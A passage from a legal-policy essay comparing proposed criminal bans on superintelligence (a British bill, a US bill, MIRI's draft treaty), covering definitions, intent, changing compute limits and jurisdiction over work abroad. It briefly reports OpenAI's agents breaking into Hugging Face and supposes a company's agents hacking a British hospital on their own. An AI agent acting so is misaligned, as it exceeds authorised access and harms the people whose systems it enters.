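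Clause 7 also covers reckless disregard. Under clause 8, the accused's activities must have carried a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and she must have ignored that risk, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The court must consider any extra precautions she took, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence. A laboratory's excellent containment system for the finished model would not count in deciding recklessness, although a judge could consider it in sentencing.

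Clause 14 prohibits intentional work on a "precursor accelerant", and of the offences it is the most likely to affect AI companies immediately. Under clause 6, the first accelerant is automated AI research and development, the objective of having AI systems do a substantial part of that work with material autonomy. A system has such autonomy if it materially influences the goals, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore stay within the law by having an engineer give that approval before each stage. Clause 6 does not require the engineer to understand what she approves, and her approval might become a formality if the AI proposed a hundred experiments an hour.

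Individuals who commit these offences face up to life imprisonment under clauses 17 and 18. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must order it to forfeit the models, code and hardware involved. The penalties apply only to activities in Britain.

The May draft also has several wrong cross-references. Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections. Clause 20 sets a fine for breaking safety precautions but cites clause 13(7), which covers ministers' review of their own risk assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9). Parliament could easily correct these errors. If it did not, a defendant would argue that the law set no penalty for what she did, and judges are more reluctant to correct drafting errors in criminal statutes than in other statutes.

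Unlike MIRI's agreement, the bill sets no limit on computation. The start-up's two-year run would not break any rule in Britain merely because of its size. A prosecutor would have to prove that the run was intended to improve one of the four skills or was reckless. Computing power matters mainly for monitoring, since the Home Secretary could require large suppliers to record who uses their chips and for what purpose.

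Clause 32 then lists what Britain should seek in an international agreement, including a ban binding all parties, restrictions on precursors, inspection and enforcement, a way for other states to join, and measures to induce them to do so. The list does not include a duty to criminalize. Britain could therefore be imprisoning people for life under this bill while its neighbours relied on licences and fines under a treaty that fully met clause 32. "Enforcement arrangements" might be broad enough to include criminal law, but ministers would not have to ask for it. Adding a duty to criminalize to the list would fix this.

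If the bill fails, Britain will have little law to build on. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that the government has not introduced the binding rules for the most powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. Ministers have gained new powers to regulate AI safety, particularly illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by October 2026.

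### The American bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

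The first definition covers far more than what most people mean by superintelligence. According to Axios, Sanders himself described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", but under his bill a system only has to match people. OpenAI's president has already suggested that a model on sale may be roughly at that level. A company could therefore be in breach on the day the law took effect, and the bill's new agency would supervise the destruction of its product.

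Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or revoking its charter. Sanders and Casar compare their bill's 20-year maximum for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But the minimum for making an atomic weapon without authority has been 25 years since 2004, so the bill is milder than the comparison suggests.

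The penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI. Covering attempts is sensible, but "circumvent" is more troubling because it might include a laboratory that stops training just below the forbidden level, which is how companies normally comply with a limit. The summary also does not specify what a defendant must have known or intended, so the statutory text would have to.

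| | MIRI's agreement | British bill | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of superintelligence | AI able to destroy humanity | AI able to damage British security seriously by defeating state authorities | AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Main prohibitions | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, banned research | Developing or facilitating superintelligence, automating AI research | Developing or deploying superintelligence, breaking the pause |
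| State of mind | For each state to decide | Intention or recklessness | Left to the statutory text |
| Longest sentence | For each state to decide | Life | 20 years |
| Company penalty | For each state to decide | £18 million or 10% of turnover | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Duty on other states to criminalize | Penalties, not necessarily criminal | Not on the list in clause 32 | General policy of seeking agreements |

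### Are the definitions too vague?

People must be able to know in advance what the criminal law prohibits. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires this in Europe, and American courts strike down vague criminal laws as a denial of due process. All three definitions of superintelligence depend on what a system could do in conditions nobody can safely test. Even one campaign can produce inconsistent definitions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal that Sobel also promoted, requires a superintelligence to be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". A tool for disabling police networks might be a superintelligence under the bill but not under the amendment.

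*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how this could go wrong. The Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges kept disagreeing about how to apply it, because they had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough. A jury applying the British recklessness clause would have to estimate the risk that a training run would help create a kind of system that has never existed.

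The best reply is that many laws use imprecise words, such as "dangerous" driving, and that courts expect more of professionals than of ordinary people. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell. French courts disagreed about what counted as a medicine, but the European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction because a man in his position should have taken legal advice. AI companies can afford such advice. MIRI's agreement would also let researchers ask the technical body whether a project falls within the ban. In *Johnson*, the US Supreme Court distinguished the clause it struck down from laws under which a jury assesses the risk of what the defendant actually did. The British bill requires that kind of assessment.

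This reply is convincing for research topics if the technical body publishes a list and answers questions quickly. It does not work for the definition of superintelligence, because a lawyer can't tell a company how capable its next model will be if the company's own engineers don't know. The treaty should use the definition to explain its purpose, and the crimes should depend on things a defendant can check, such as the size of a training run.

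### Presuming what a developer wanted

MIRI's presumption about a developer's purpose, in Article II(2)(a), applies "for the purposes of this Agreement", so it governs how states deal with one another. If China finds an unauthorized run above the ban's threshold in Texas, it can demand that Washington stop the run without proving what the developer wanted. This seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence, under which the prosecution has to prove guilt, but no one is imprisoned on the basis of MIRI's presumption.

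The presumption becomes a problem if a legislature copies it into its criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a trial judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the murder conviction because jurors might have thought the prosecution no longer had to prove intent. Likewise, an American judge could not tell a jury to assume that a company with an oversized training run was trying to build superintelligence.

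Under clause 8(2) of the British bill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk if the accused's work materially improved a precursor skill. A better general-purpose model is usually also better at hacking and persuasion, so nearly every new model would meet this condition. Clause 8(3) treats a failure to follow official precautions as enough to prove the rest of the recklessness requirement unless there is evidence to the contrary, an exception that clause 8(2) lacks. Clause 22 also makes people guilty if they take part in another person's offence, unless they can show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing to one, and took all reasonable steps to avoid doing so.

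Defenders of these clauses could point out that the company knows what it tested and what its engineers warned about, while the prosecutor may not. British courts accept this argument for some offences. In 2004 the Law Lords decided two burden-of-proof cases together. In the first, they held that a man found drunk in charge of his car could fairly be required to prove that he was not likely to drive. The second concerned membership of a banned terrorist group, which then carried up to ten years in prison. They held that the accused had only to raise some evidence for his defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove it.

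An offence with a life sentence is much closer to the terrorism case, so the courts would probably weaken the British presumptions in the same way. That would be tolerable, since a company would still have to produce its test results to support its defence. But drafters can avoid most of the dispute by leaving purpose out of the basic offence and letting judges impose a longer sentence if prosecutors prove that the accused was trying to build superintelligence.

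### A limit that can change overnight

Article III of MIRI's agreement lets the head of the technical body immediately change the computation limits, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council that governs the agreement, initially just the United States and China, approves it. A fast procedure makes sense because a new algorithm could make a previously safe limit dangerous within weeks.

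Criminal law can't follow a change in the threshold so easily. Suppose the start-up begins a lawful six-day run on Monday morning, and on Wednesday the technical body lowers the monitoring threshold from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The start-up's sixteen H100s reach the new limit in less than 18 hours, so it passed that limit on Tuesday. Punishing the start-up for what it did on Tuesday would break the rule against retroactive crimes. It could be punished for continuing on Thursday without breaking that rule, but this would still be unfair if nobody had told it about the change.

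Drug law has a good answer to part of this objection. New synthetic drugs were appearing faster than Congress could ban them, so Congress let the Attorney General temporarily add a substance to the controlled list after 30 days' notice. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). British ministers can also ban a new drug for up to a year, but simple possession is not a crime during that time. Legislatures can therefore let someone else fill in a detail of an offence quickly, as long as they create the offence themselves and people receive notice.

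Unlike those officials, MIRI's technical body would not answer to national governments. This matters in the United States because of a ruling on the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol's parties meet regularly to agree on exemptions and quantities. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that such decisions were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. An American agency would have to adopt each new AI limit itself, which it could do within days if Congress had authorized it in advance.

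If a temporary limit lapses, a developer who broke it on day 20 might come to trial a year later, when the same run would be lawful again. Many legal systems give a defendant the benefit of a milder law passed after the offence. Germany makes an exception for laws intended to last only a limited time. Other parties would need a similar exception, or developers might break a limit in the hope that the council would let it lapse.

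### An illustrative article

The wording below is illustrative and does not come from any of the drafts. "The limit" means the amount of computation above which the treaty bans a training run, such as MIRI's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. "The technical body" means the treaty's own authority.

> **Criminal offences**
>
> 1. Each party shall make it a criminal offence for any person, including a public official:
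>    - (a) to begin a training run planned to exceed the limit, or to continue a run beyond the limit, without permission from the technical body, if the person knows the size of the run or is reckless about it;
>    - (b) to organize, direct or finance such a run, or supply computing power for it, knowing that it will exceed the limit without permission.
> 2. Each party shall give its authorities power to order any person to stop a training run that may be dangerous, and shall make it a criminal offence to knowingly disobey such an order or to conceal a run to avoid one.
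> 3. The prosecution must prove every element of these offences, but need not prove that anyone intended to create superintelligence or that the model was dangerous.
> 4. The maximum sentence for an individual under paragraph 1 shall be at least ten years in prison. Companies shall face criminal or administrative fines large enough to deter them.
> 5. If the technical body lowers the limit, each party shall publish the new limit in its own law within 14 days. Paragraph 1 shall apply the new limit only to computing done after publication, and shall continue to apply to that computing if the limit later rises.
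> 6. As far as its constitution allows, each party shall also make it a criminal offence to conspire to commit these offences or to publish banned research. A party that does not create one of these offences shall explain to the other parties which constitutional rule prevents it.

Paragraph 1 defines the act by the size of the run. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk that the run will exceed the limit. A jury can assess that risk far more easily than the risk of creating superintelligence. The offence starts when a developer begins a run planned to exceed the limit, so police can act before the run passes it. Buying chips is not enough to commit the offence, because too many honest businesses buy them.

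Permission must come from the technical body so that a government cannot use a licence to exempt a laboratory it favours. The article covers public officials for the same reason. Financiers and cloud providers commit a crime only if they know about the illegal run, so a bank that lends to an AI company does not have to audit the company's training plans.

The stop order in paragraph 2 is meant for emergencies. Canadian authorities could tell the Toronto start-up's founder on Wednesday to stop, and she would commit a crime only if she knowingly ignored them. That gives her better notice than an announcement by an international body she may never have heard of. The power could be abused against a company's rivals, so national law should let her challenge the order in court quickly. She would still have to stop the run in the meantime.

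Paragraph 3 is meant to keep MIRI's presumption out of criminal trials. Someone who trains a harmless translation model above the limit is therefore as guilty as someone who hopes to build superintelligence. However, the translation model's developer could have asked for permission, and a judge can give her a much shorter sentence.

Paragraph 4 requires each party to set a maximum sentence of at least ten years, so a court could still give a junior engineer a suspended sentence. Both national bills would meet this requirement. Countries that never impose life imprisonment could also meet it, though they would have difficulty with a treaty modelled on the British penalties. The choice between criminal and administrative fines accommodates countries such as Germany that do not recognize corporate crime.

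The fourteen days allowed in paragraph 5 are a guess at what a well-prepared government could manage. Countries would publish on different days, leaving a short period in which the same run was criminal in one country and lawful in another. Stop orders could cover most of that period. The final words of paragraph 5 prevent a developer from escaping punishment because a temporary limit has lapsed.

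Paragraph 6 contains the article's only safeguard clause. If the United States relied on it, an American researcher could lawfully publish a method for building a dangerous model with a hundredth of the computation now needed, and the other parties could respond only by lowering the limit before someone used the method.

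## Nationals who work abroad

A researcher whose work becomes a crime in one country can move to another where it is still lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents individuals from avoiding punishment this way, because it requires each state to punish its own nationals wherever they make a weapon. The British superintelligence bill does not prevent this, and MIRI's agreement has no express rule about it.

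### Territory and nationality

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over what happens within its borders, including what foreigners do there. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority to punish its nationals for what they do abroad. The two can overlap, so a Briton who kills someone in Kenya could face trial in either country.

Governments seldom object when another state punishes its own nationals, who get a passport, consular help and a right to come home in return. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court upheld fines of $60,000 against Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in France, because he still owed allegiance to the United States. He had ignored subpoenas to testify about the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. Many states also refuse to extradite their citizens, so they need to be able to try them at home.

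Civil-law countries such as France, Germany and China usually apply much of their criminal code to their nationals abroad. Common-law countries, whose legal tradition comes from England, generally apply criminal law within their own territory and extend it abroad one offence at a time. English trials depended on local juries and live witnesses, which made a crime in Peru hard to try in London. British courts can try a Briton for a murder in Peru, but they usually leave a theft there to Peru's courts. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If Sanders and Casar's bill did not mention conduct abroad, an American who broke the ban in another country would probably have a good defence.

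France, a civil-law country, can prosecute its nationals for the most serious category of crime wherever they commit it. But if an offence carries ten years or less, the act must also be a crime where it took place, and the victim or the foreign government must have complained. An AI offence with a ten-year maximum would fall into this lower category. France could then not prosecute a French researcher for working in a country with no ban, where the government might be paying her salary. To prevent this, France would have to waive both conditions, as it has for sexual offences against children abroad.

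### What Article VII(1)(c) requires

Article VII(1)(c) of the Convention requires each member state to extend its criminal law to prohibited activity by its nationals abroad. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) describes the rule as covering activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons possessing its nationality". Common-law countries therefore had to depart from their usual practice of criminalizing only acts on their own territory. "Anywhere" includes countries outside the Convention, and there is no exception for acts that are lawful locally, so a German chemist who made sarin in North Korea, for example, would be committing a crime under German law.

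Germany adopted such a rule before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. After German companies helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s, the German parliament made it a crime in 1990 for Germans to work on chemical weapons abroad, even where local law allowed it. About two thirds of the Convention's parties now report criminal laws that apply abroad.

Article VII(1)(c) covers only "natural persons", so it does not require a state to punish its companies for what they do abroad. It also does not require a state to punish foreign residents for what they do there. If a Canadian who has lived in Berlin for twenty years made a weapon on a trip abroad, Germany would have no duty under this clause to prosecute her.

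Negotiators may have left companies out because countries disagree about how to determine a company's nationality. Britain goes by where a company was incorporated, while some European countries have gone by where it is managed. The OPCW advises legislators to define "person" so that it includes companies, but its sample clause on acts abroad begins "Any natural person", so a legislature that copied it would leave companies out. These gaps do little harm when the offender is a lone poisoner, but they would do much more in AI, where companies pay for the large training runs and laboratories in London and San Francisco employ many foreigners.

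The Convention has a stricter rule that would suit AI rather well. States must forbid anyone under their jurisdiction from making, acquiring, keeping or using Schedule 1 chemicals in countries outside the Convention, even for medical research that the state could license at home. International inspectors have no right to check laboratories in those countries. Under MIRI's agreement, a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is lawful if inspectors approve it. Inspectors would not be present in a country that had not joined, so a treaty could forbid its parties' nationals from taking part in any run of that size there.

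### Who the national laws cover

Britain went further than the Convention required on companies. Section 3 of its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies the main offences abroad to UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and companies incorporated in the UK, but not to foreign residents. The result can be odd, because "UK national" includes British Nationals (Overseas), a status created for people in Hong Kong. Making nerve gas in Macau is therefore a British crime for someone with that status who has never visited Britain, but not for an Australian who has lived in Leeds since childhood.

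GovInfo's *Chemical Weapons* sets out the American statute's four grounds of jurisdiction. The statute covers conduct in the United States, conduct by an American national abroad, conduct that harms an American abroad, and conduct that harms property the US government owns, leases or uses. The definitions in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) include corporations among "persons" but give "national" its meaning in immigration law, so a Delaware company is probably not a national. Prosecutors could argue that the company acted through its American employees, but a company that staffed the project with foreigners could rebut that argument. Permanent residents are not nationals either.

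Britain's National Security (State Threats) Act deals with both companies and residents. Parliament passed it on 8 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*. The Act lets the Home Secretary designate bodies that carry out hostile acts for foreign powers, and makes it a crime to support, assist or take benefits from them. As amended in committee, UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* applies the support and assistance offences to conduct wholly abroad only if the offender is a "UK person" or works for the Crown.

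The National Security Act 2023 defines a "UK person" as a UK national, a company or association formed under UK law, or any individual "who lives in the United Kingdom". Universities already have to work with this definition, and the University of Cambridge's *National Security Act 2023* warns researchers with partners abroad that the Act covers residents as well as nationals. The definition's weakness is that it covers foreign nationals only while they live in the UK. A French engineer who lives in London is still a UK person during a month in Dubai, but she stops being one if she moves there.

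| Law or draft | Nationals abroad | Home companies abroad | Foreign residents abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII(1)(c) | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US chemical weapons statute | Yes | Probably not | No |
| UK State Threats Act 2026 | Yes | Yes | While they still live in the UK |
| UK superintelligence bill, work wholly abroad | No | No | No |
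| MIRI's agreement | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |

### Clause 38 and MIRI's silence

Under clause 38 of ControlAI's draft bill, activities are an offence only if they are carried out in the UK, meaning that "a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" must happen there. Under the same clause, work done wholly outside the UK is not by itself an offence.

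The clause is broad within Britain. A person counts as engaging in activities there if she directs, controls or materially influences them, or causes them to happen. Courts may consider who approved the funding, who could cancel the project, who allocated staff and computing power, and who set the technical goals. An executive who did all this from California for a training run in London could commit the offence.

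The bill would not make it a crime for anyone, even a British citizen, to run the same project in California. Its drafters clearly knew that the danger could come from abroad. Clause 34 requires ministers to prepare plans, including a role for the armed forces, in case superintelligence seems likely to emerge "within or outside the United Kingdom". It would be strange to plan a military response to a foreign laboratory without being able to prosecute a Briton who runs it.

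There is a case for this restraint while Britain acts alone. A life sentence for doing a job that is lawful where one lives would be harsh, and it would do little good if everyone else in the laboratory could carry on. The case is much weaker once there is a treaty. Parliament extended the chemical weapons offences to nationals abroad in the same Act that let Britain join the Convention, and the superintelligence bill could allow ministers to extend its offences in the same way when an agreement comes into force.

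MIRI's agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, is harder to interpret because its duties concern entities within a party's jurisdiction. One government could read this to include citizens abroad, since international law allows states to legislate for them. Another could take "jurisdiction" to mean only its own territory and places it controls, as the word often does in human rights treaties. Both readings are reasonable, which is a good reason to settle the matter in the text.

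### Three ways to leave

A British researcher who moves to a laboratory in a country outside the treaty and trains a model above the limit there commits no offence under clause 38. A rule like the one in the 1996 Act would make the training an offence, and the police could arrest her when she returned to Britain.

Her Indian colleague, who lived in London for ten years and moved with her, would escape both the 1996 rule and the newer definition of a UK person. Britain could instead punish him for leaving to do the work, since he would commit that offence on British soil. Resolution 2178 does something similar for terrorism, covering a state's nationals and other people who set out from its territory. Such an offence would be tolerable if prosecutors had to prove that he had agreed to join a specific illegal run, but alarming if they could infer his purpose from his being an AI engineer with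 a one-way ticket.

If the researcher stays in London and runs the model on a cluster abroad, jurisdiction is mainly a question of territory. English courts faced a similar question in *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010). Sheppard had published racist material from England, including articles by Whittle, on his website, whose server was in California. The Court of Appeal upheld jurisdiction because a "substantial measure" of the activity took place in England, including writing, editing, uploading and controlling the material. Clause 38 uses much the same test. A researcher who designs, starts and monitors a run from London has probably taken a substantial part of the steps there, even though every calculation happens abroad.

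Her design work could also count as facilitating superintelligence under clause 7, and she does all of it in London. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a consultant who spends two hours a week in London reviewing a foreign team's results. Other British laws have a lower threshold. For bribery, it is enough that "any act or omission which forms part of the offence" takes place in the country, according to Better Regulation's *Offences under this Act*. An AI law could use that test without criminalizing people who answer one email at Heathrow, provided prosecutors had to prove that they knew about the illegal run.

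The third route is a foreign subsidiary. Suppose a British company sets up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, hires local staff and has them train the model. A branch office would be part of the British company, but a subsidiary is a separate legal person with the nationality of the place where it was incorporated. Neither section 3 of the 1996 Act nor a similar AI law would cover it. Under clause 38, prosecutors would have to show that the parent took a substantial part of the organisational steps in Britain, or that its directors committed a facilitation offence through what they did in London. If the directors met in Zurich and left the details to local managers, prosecutors might be unable to show either.

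Applying the law directly to the subsidiary causes conflict with other governments. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within months. Congress used a better method in 2012, when it made American parent companies liable to civil penalties for forbidden dealings with Iran by foreign companies they own or control. An AI treaty could likewise require each state to punish a parent that fails to prevent its subsidiary from exceeding the limit. The parent has assets at home and controls the subsidiary's budget.

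### Should a ban follow people abroad?

The case for extending the ban to nationals abroad rests on how few people matter to the work, probably only hundreds by MIRI's estimate. If a few dozen of them moved to a rich country outside the treaty that had plenty of chips, a purely territorial ban might delay superintelligence by little more than the time it took them to settle in. It could even make things worse, since the work would continue where no inspector could see it. Extending the law to nationals would not stop all of them from moving, but those who expected to visit family or return to a university post one day would have much more to lose.

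American export rules provide some evidence that people respond to laws that bind them abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, from supporting advanced chip-making in China without a licence, even though the work was legal under Chinese law. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. These staff worked for a large company with strong reasons to avoid trouble with the American government, so an idealist or a very well-paid scientist might be harder to deter.

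The most practical objection is that the evidence, such as training logs, would be in a foreign data centre, and a government that welcomed the project would be very unlikely to hand it over. Prosecutors can sometimes manage without that government's help. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, went to North Korea in 2019 to speak at a cryptocurrency conference. He told the FBI about the trip himself and let agents search his phone, which made him much easier to convict than a more discreet person would have been. They arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break sanctions, and a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

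States can also act on weaker evidence if they seek penalties other than prison. Under the American chemical weapons law, courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation if the government shows that a violation is more likely than not. The president can also withdraw an offender's right to export from the United States after a hearing, and a provision reproduced on GovInfo expressly includes Americans abroad. A $100,000 penalty would not worry a leading AI researcher, but her employer would worry about losing access to American chips.

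It may also seem wrong to punish someone for an act that is lawful where she did it. States often accept that their citizens may do things abroad that are illegal at home. Ireland, for example, amended its constitution in 1992 to protect women's freedom to travel for abortions. But an abortion in Liverpool did not put people in Ireland at risk, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control in one country could harm everyone. Punishment would still be unfair to a person who left Britain as a baby and has no idea what British law forbids, so prosecutors should have to show that people like her knew of the ban.

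A determined researcher could also change nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment company AMEC, was an American citizen when the 2022 rules came out, but by 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese. A country that wanted an AI laboratory could make this easier by offering researchers citizenship as well as salaries. The United Arab Emirates has offered citizenship to selected foreign scientists since 2021.

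Nationality jurisdiction usually depends on the person's nationality when they acted, so renouncing it after a training run would not help. Someone who renounced it before starting would escape nationality jurisdiction, but she would first need another citizenship to avoid becoming stateless, and she might lose the right to live in her old country. Most people will not do that for a job. Those who would are probably the most committed, and nationality jurisdiction can't do much about them.

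The threat of prison could also keep people abroad. A researcher who has already broken the law has less reason to quit if she can never go home. The British bill would require ministers to reduce liability for people who help prosecutors before coming under investigation. A law covering nationals abroad should similarly reduce liability for anyone who stops work and reports what the laboratory is doing.

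The illustrative article on criminal offences would therefore need a further paragraph:

> Each party shall apply these offences to acts committed anywhere by its nationals, by individuals who live in its territory and by companies formed under its law, whether or not those acts are lawful where they take place. An offence takes place in a party's territory if any part of the conduct occurs there. Each party shall also penalize a company formed under its law that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a subsidiary from committing these offences.

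The words "whether or not the act is lawful" would require France to waive its conditions for prosecuting lesser offences committed abroad. The clause on residents would cover a foreign engineer who lives in the country and takes a long business trip abroad, but not one who has emigrated. Extending the clause to anyone who had lived in the country during the previous five years would cover the emigrant too, though his own government might well object that a country he has left should not imprison him.

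## Foreign laboratories and states outside the treaty

Britain can punish a British engineer who joins a laboratory abroad because she is still British, but her new colleagues may have no tie to Britain. Suppose most countries have joined a superintelligence treaty but the United Arab Emirates has not. A company in Abu Dhabi, with no staff from any treaty country, trains a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit but legal under Emirati law.

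Britain would need a recognised legal basis to prosecute people at a foreign laboratory. Lawyers developed the usual bases to deal with harm that had already happened, that somebody intended, or that threatened one state in particular. A superintelligence would endanger every state equally, and the harm may never happen.

### States that stay out

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave the reason in 1927, when it held that the rules binding states come "from their own free will". The Emirates would therefore not break any treaty by allowing the run.

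A state can accept a treaty's rules without joining it. This matters for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which China would almost certainly not accept as a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

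A treaty rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, which happens when states generally follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to. That usually takes years, and a state that objects from the beginning, as a government planning its own AI project surely would, can normally stay exempt.

Most arms treaties can work despite a few holdouts. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, but the treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear powers down. Scher and colleagues think a single such failure would defeat a superintelligence ban. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years.

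### What is left of the *Lotus*

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The judgment left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad.

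On that reading, Britain could criminalize the Abu Dhabi run, because no rule of international law forbids states from punishing foreigners for training AI models. But by the same reasoning, Saudi Arabia could imprison a Danish brewer for making beer in Copenhagen.

Few governments would rely on such a broad reading today. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* finds that states in practice follow a 1935 Harvard research project, under which a state needs a positive ground for applying its law abroad. In a 2002 International Court of Justice case over a Belgian arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister, the *Joint separate opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* called the passage behind the broad reading "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations", although the three judges thought it might still matter for international crimes.

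The judgment also has a narrower basis, which has lasted better. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment because part of the offence, the deaths, took place aboard a Turkish ship. Treaties have since reversed the result for collisions, but in 2020 an arbitral tribunal reasoned similarly about two Indian fishermen whom Italian marines had shot from an Italian merchant ship. It found that both India and Italy had jurisdiction, though the marines' official immunity prevented India from trying them. Csernus, in *Might contain traces of Lotus*, notes that the tribunal relied heavily on the 1927 judgment. This reasoning does not help Britain with Abu Dhabi, because all the conduct takes place on Emirati soil and nobody has died.

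New grounds for jurisdiction can still develop. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, describes a test that American legal scholars and judges published in 2018. Under this test, a state may legislate on a subject if it has a "genuine connection" to it. The connection is usually one of the established grounds, but others can qualify if enough states come to accept them.

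### Harm that crosses a border

Under the effects doctrine, a state may punish conduct abroad because of its consequences at home. The simplest case is a man who shoots across a border and kills somebody on the other side. American courts extended the idea to business in 1945, when they applied antitrust law to an agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential American summary from 1987, covers conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" in the state's territory.

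A superintelligence that escaped control in Abu Dhabi and killed everyone in Britain would clearly have a substantial effect there. Britain might also be able to claim jurisdiction before any harm occurred, because the American wording includes intended effects. In *United States v. Ricardo* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of smugglers caught at sea before their marijuana reached the United States.

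But the smugglers intended the drugs to arrive, while the Abu Dhabi company intends to sell a product it believes is safe. Britain would have to base jurisdiction on an effect that is only possible, and just as possible everywhere else. Ryngaert doubts that even a real effect is always enough on its own, partly because people cannot be expected to know every country's criminal law. If a risk of global harm were enough, the company's engineers would have to obey more than 190 criminal codes, and an island state could prosecute Texan oil executives for rising seas.

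The doctrine would be much more useful after a smaller accident. Suppose the company's agents broke into a British hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. British hacking law already covers attacks from abroad on computers in Britain. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a person at the company had the necessary knowledge and intent, which could be difficult if the agents acted on their own.

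### Victims abroad

Some states punish foreigners who harm their nationals abroad, which lawyers call passive personality jurisdiction. Article 6 of the Turkish penal code of 1926 allowed this if the police arrested the offender in Turkey, but reduced the sentence by a third. The court in the *Lotus* case did not decide whether Article 6 was lawful, and Serdy considers it a common mistake to cite the judgment as approval.

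States came to accept jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality later, mainly because of terrorism. In 1985 Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, hijacked a Jordanian airliner in Beirut. American courts convicted him, although the only connection to the United States was that a few Americans were aboard. By 2002 Higgins and colleagues thought this kind of jurisdiction met little opposition, at least for certain offences.

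Before a disaster, jurisdiction based on the victims' nationality adds almost nothing to the effects doctrine. A superintelligence might threaten all 69 million people in Britain, far more than any hijacker could, but none of them is a victim yet. Attempted murder usually has an intended victim, but the Abu Dhabi engineers do not want to hurt anyone. This ground might help after a limited disaster, for example if the company's system killed British tourists in Dubai without affecting Britain itself.

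### Threats to the state itself

Protective jurisdiction covers foreigners whose acts abroad threaten a state's security or a few other vital interests. Spying and forging another country's money are standard examples. A state can use this jurisdiction before any harm occurs. In *United States v. Pizzarusso* (1968), an American court convicted a Canadian woman who had lied on a visa application at the US consulate in Montreal. The crime was complete when she lied, and prosecutors did not need to show that she had entered the United States or done any damage there.

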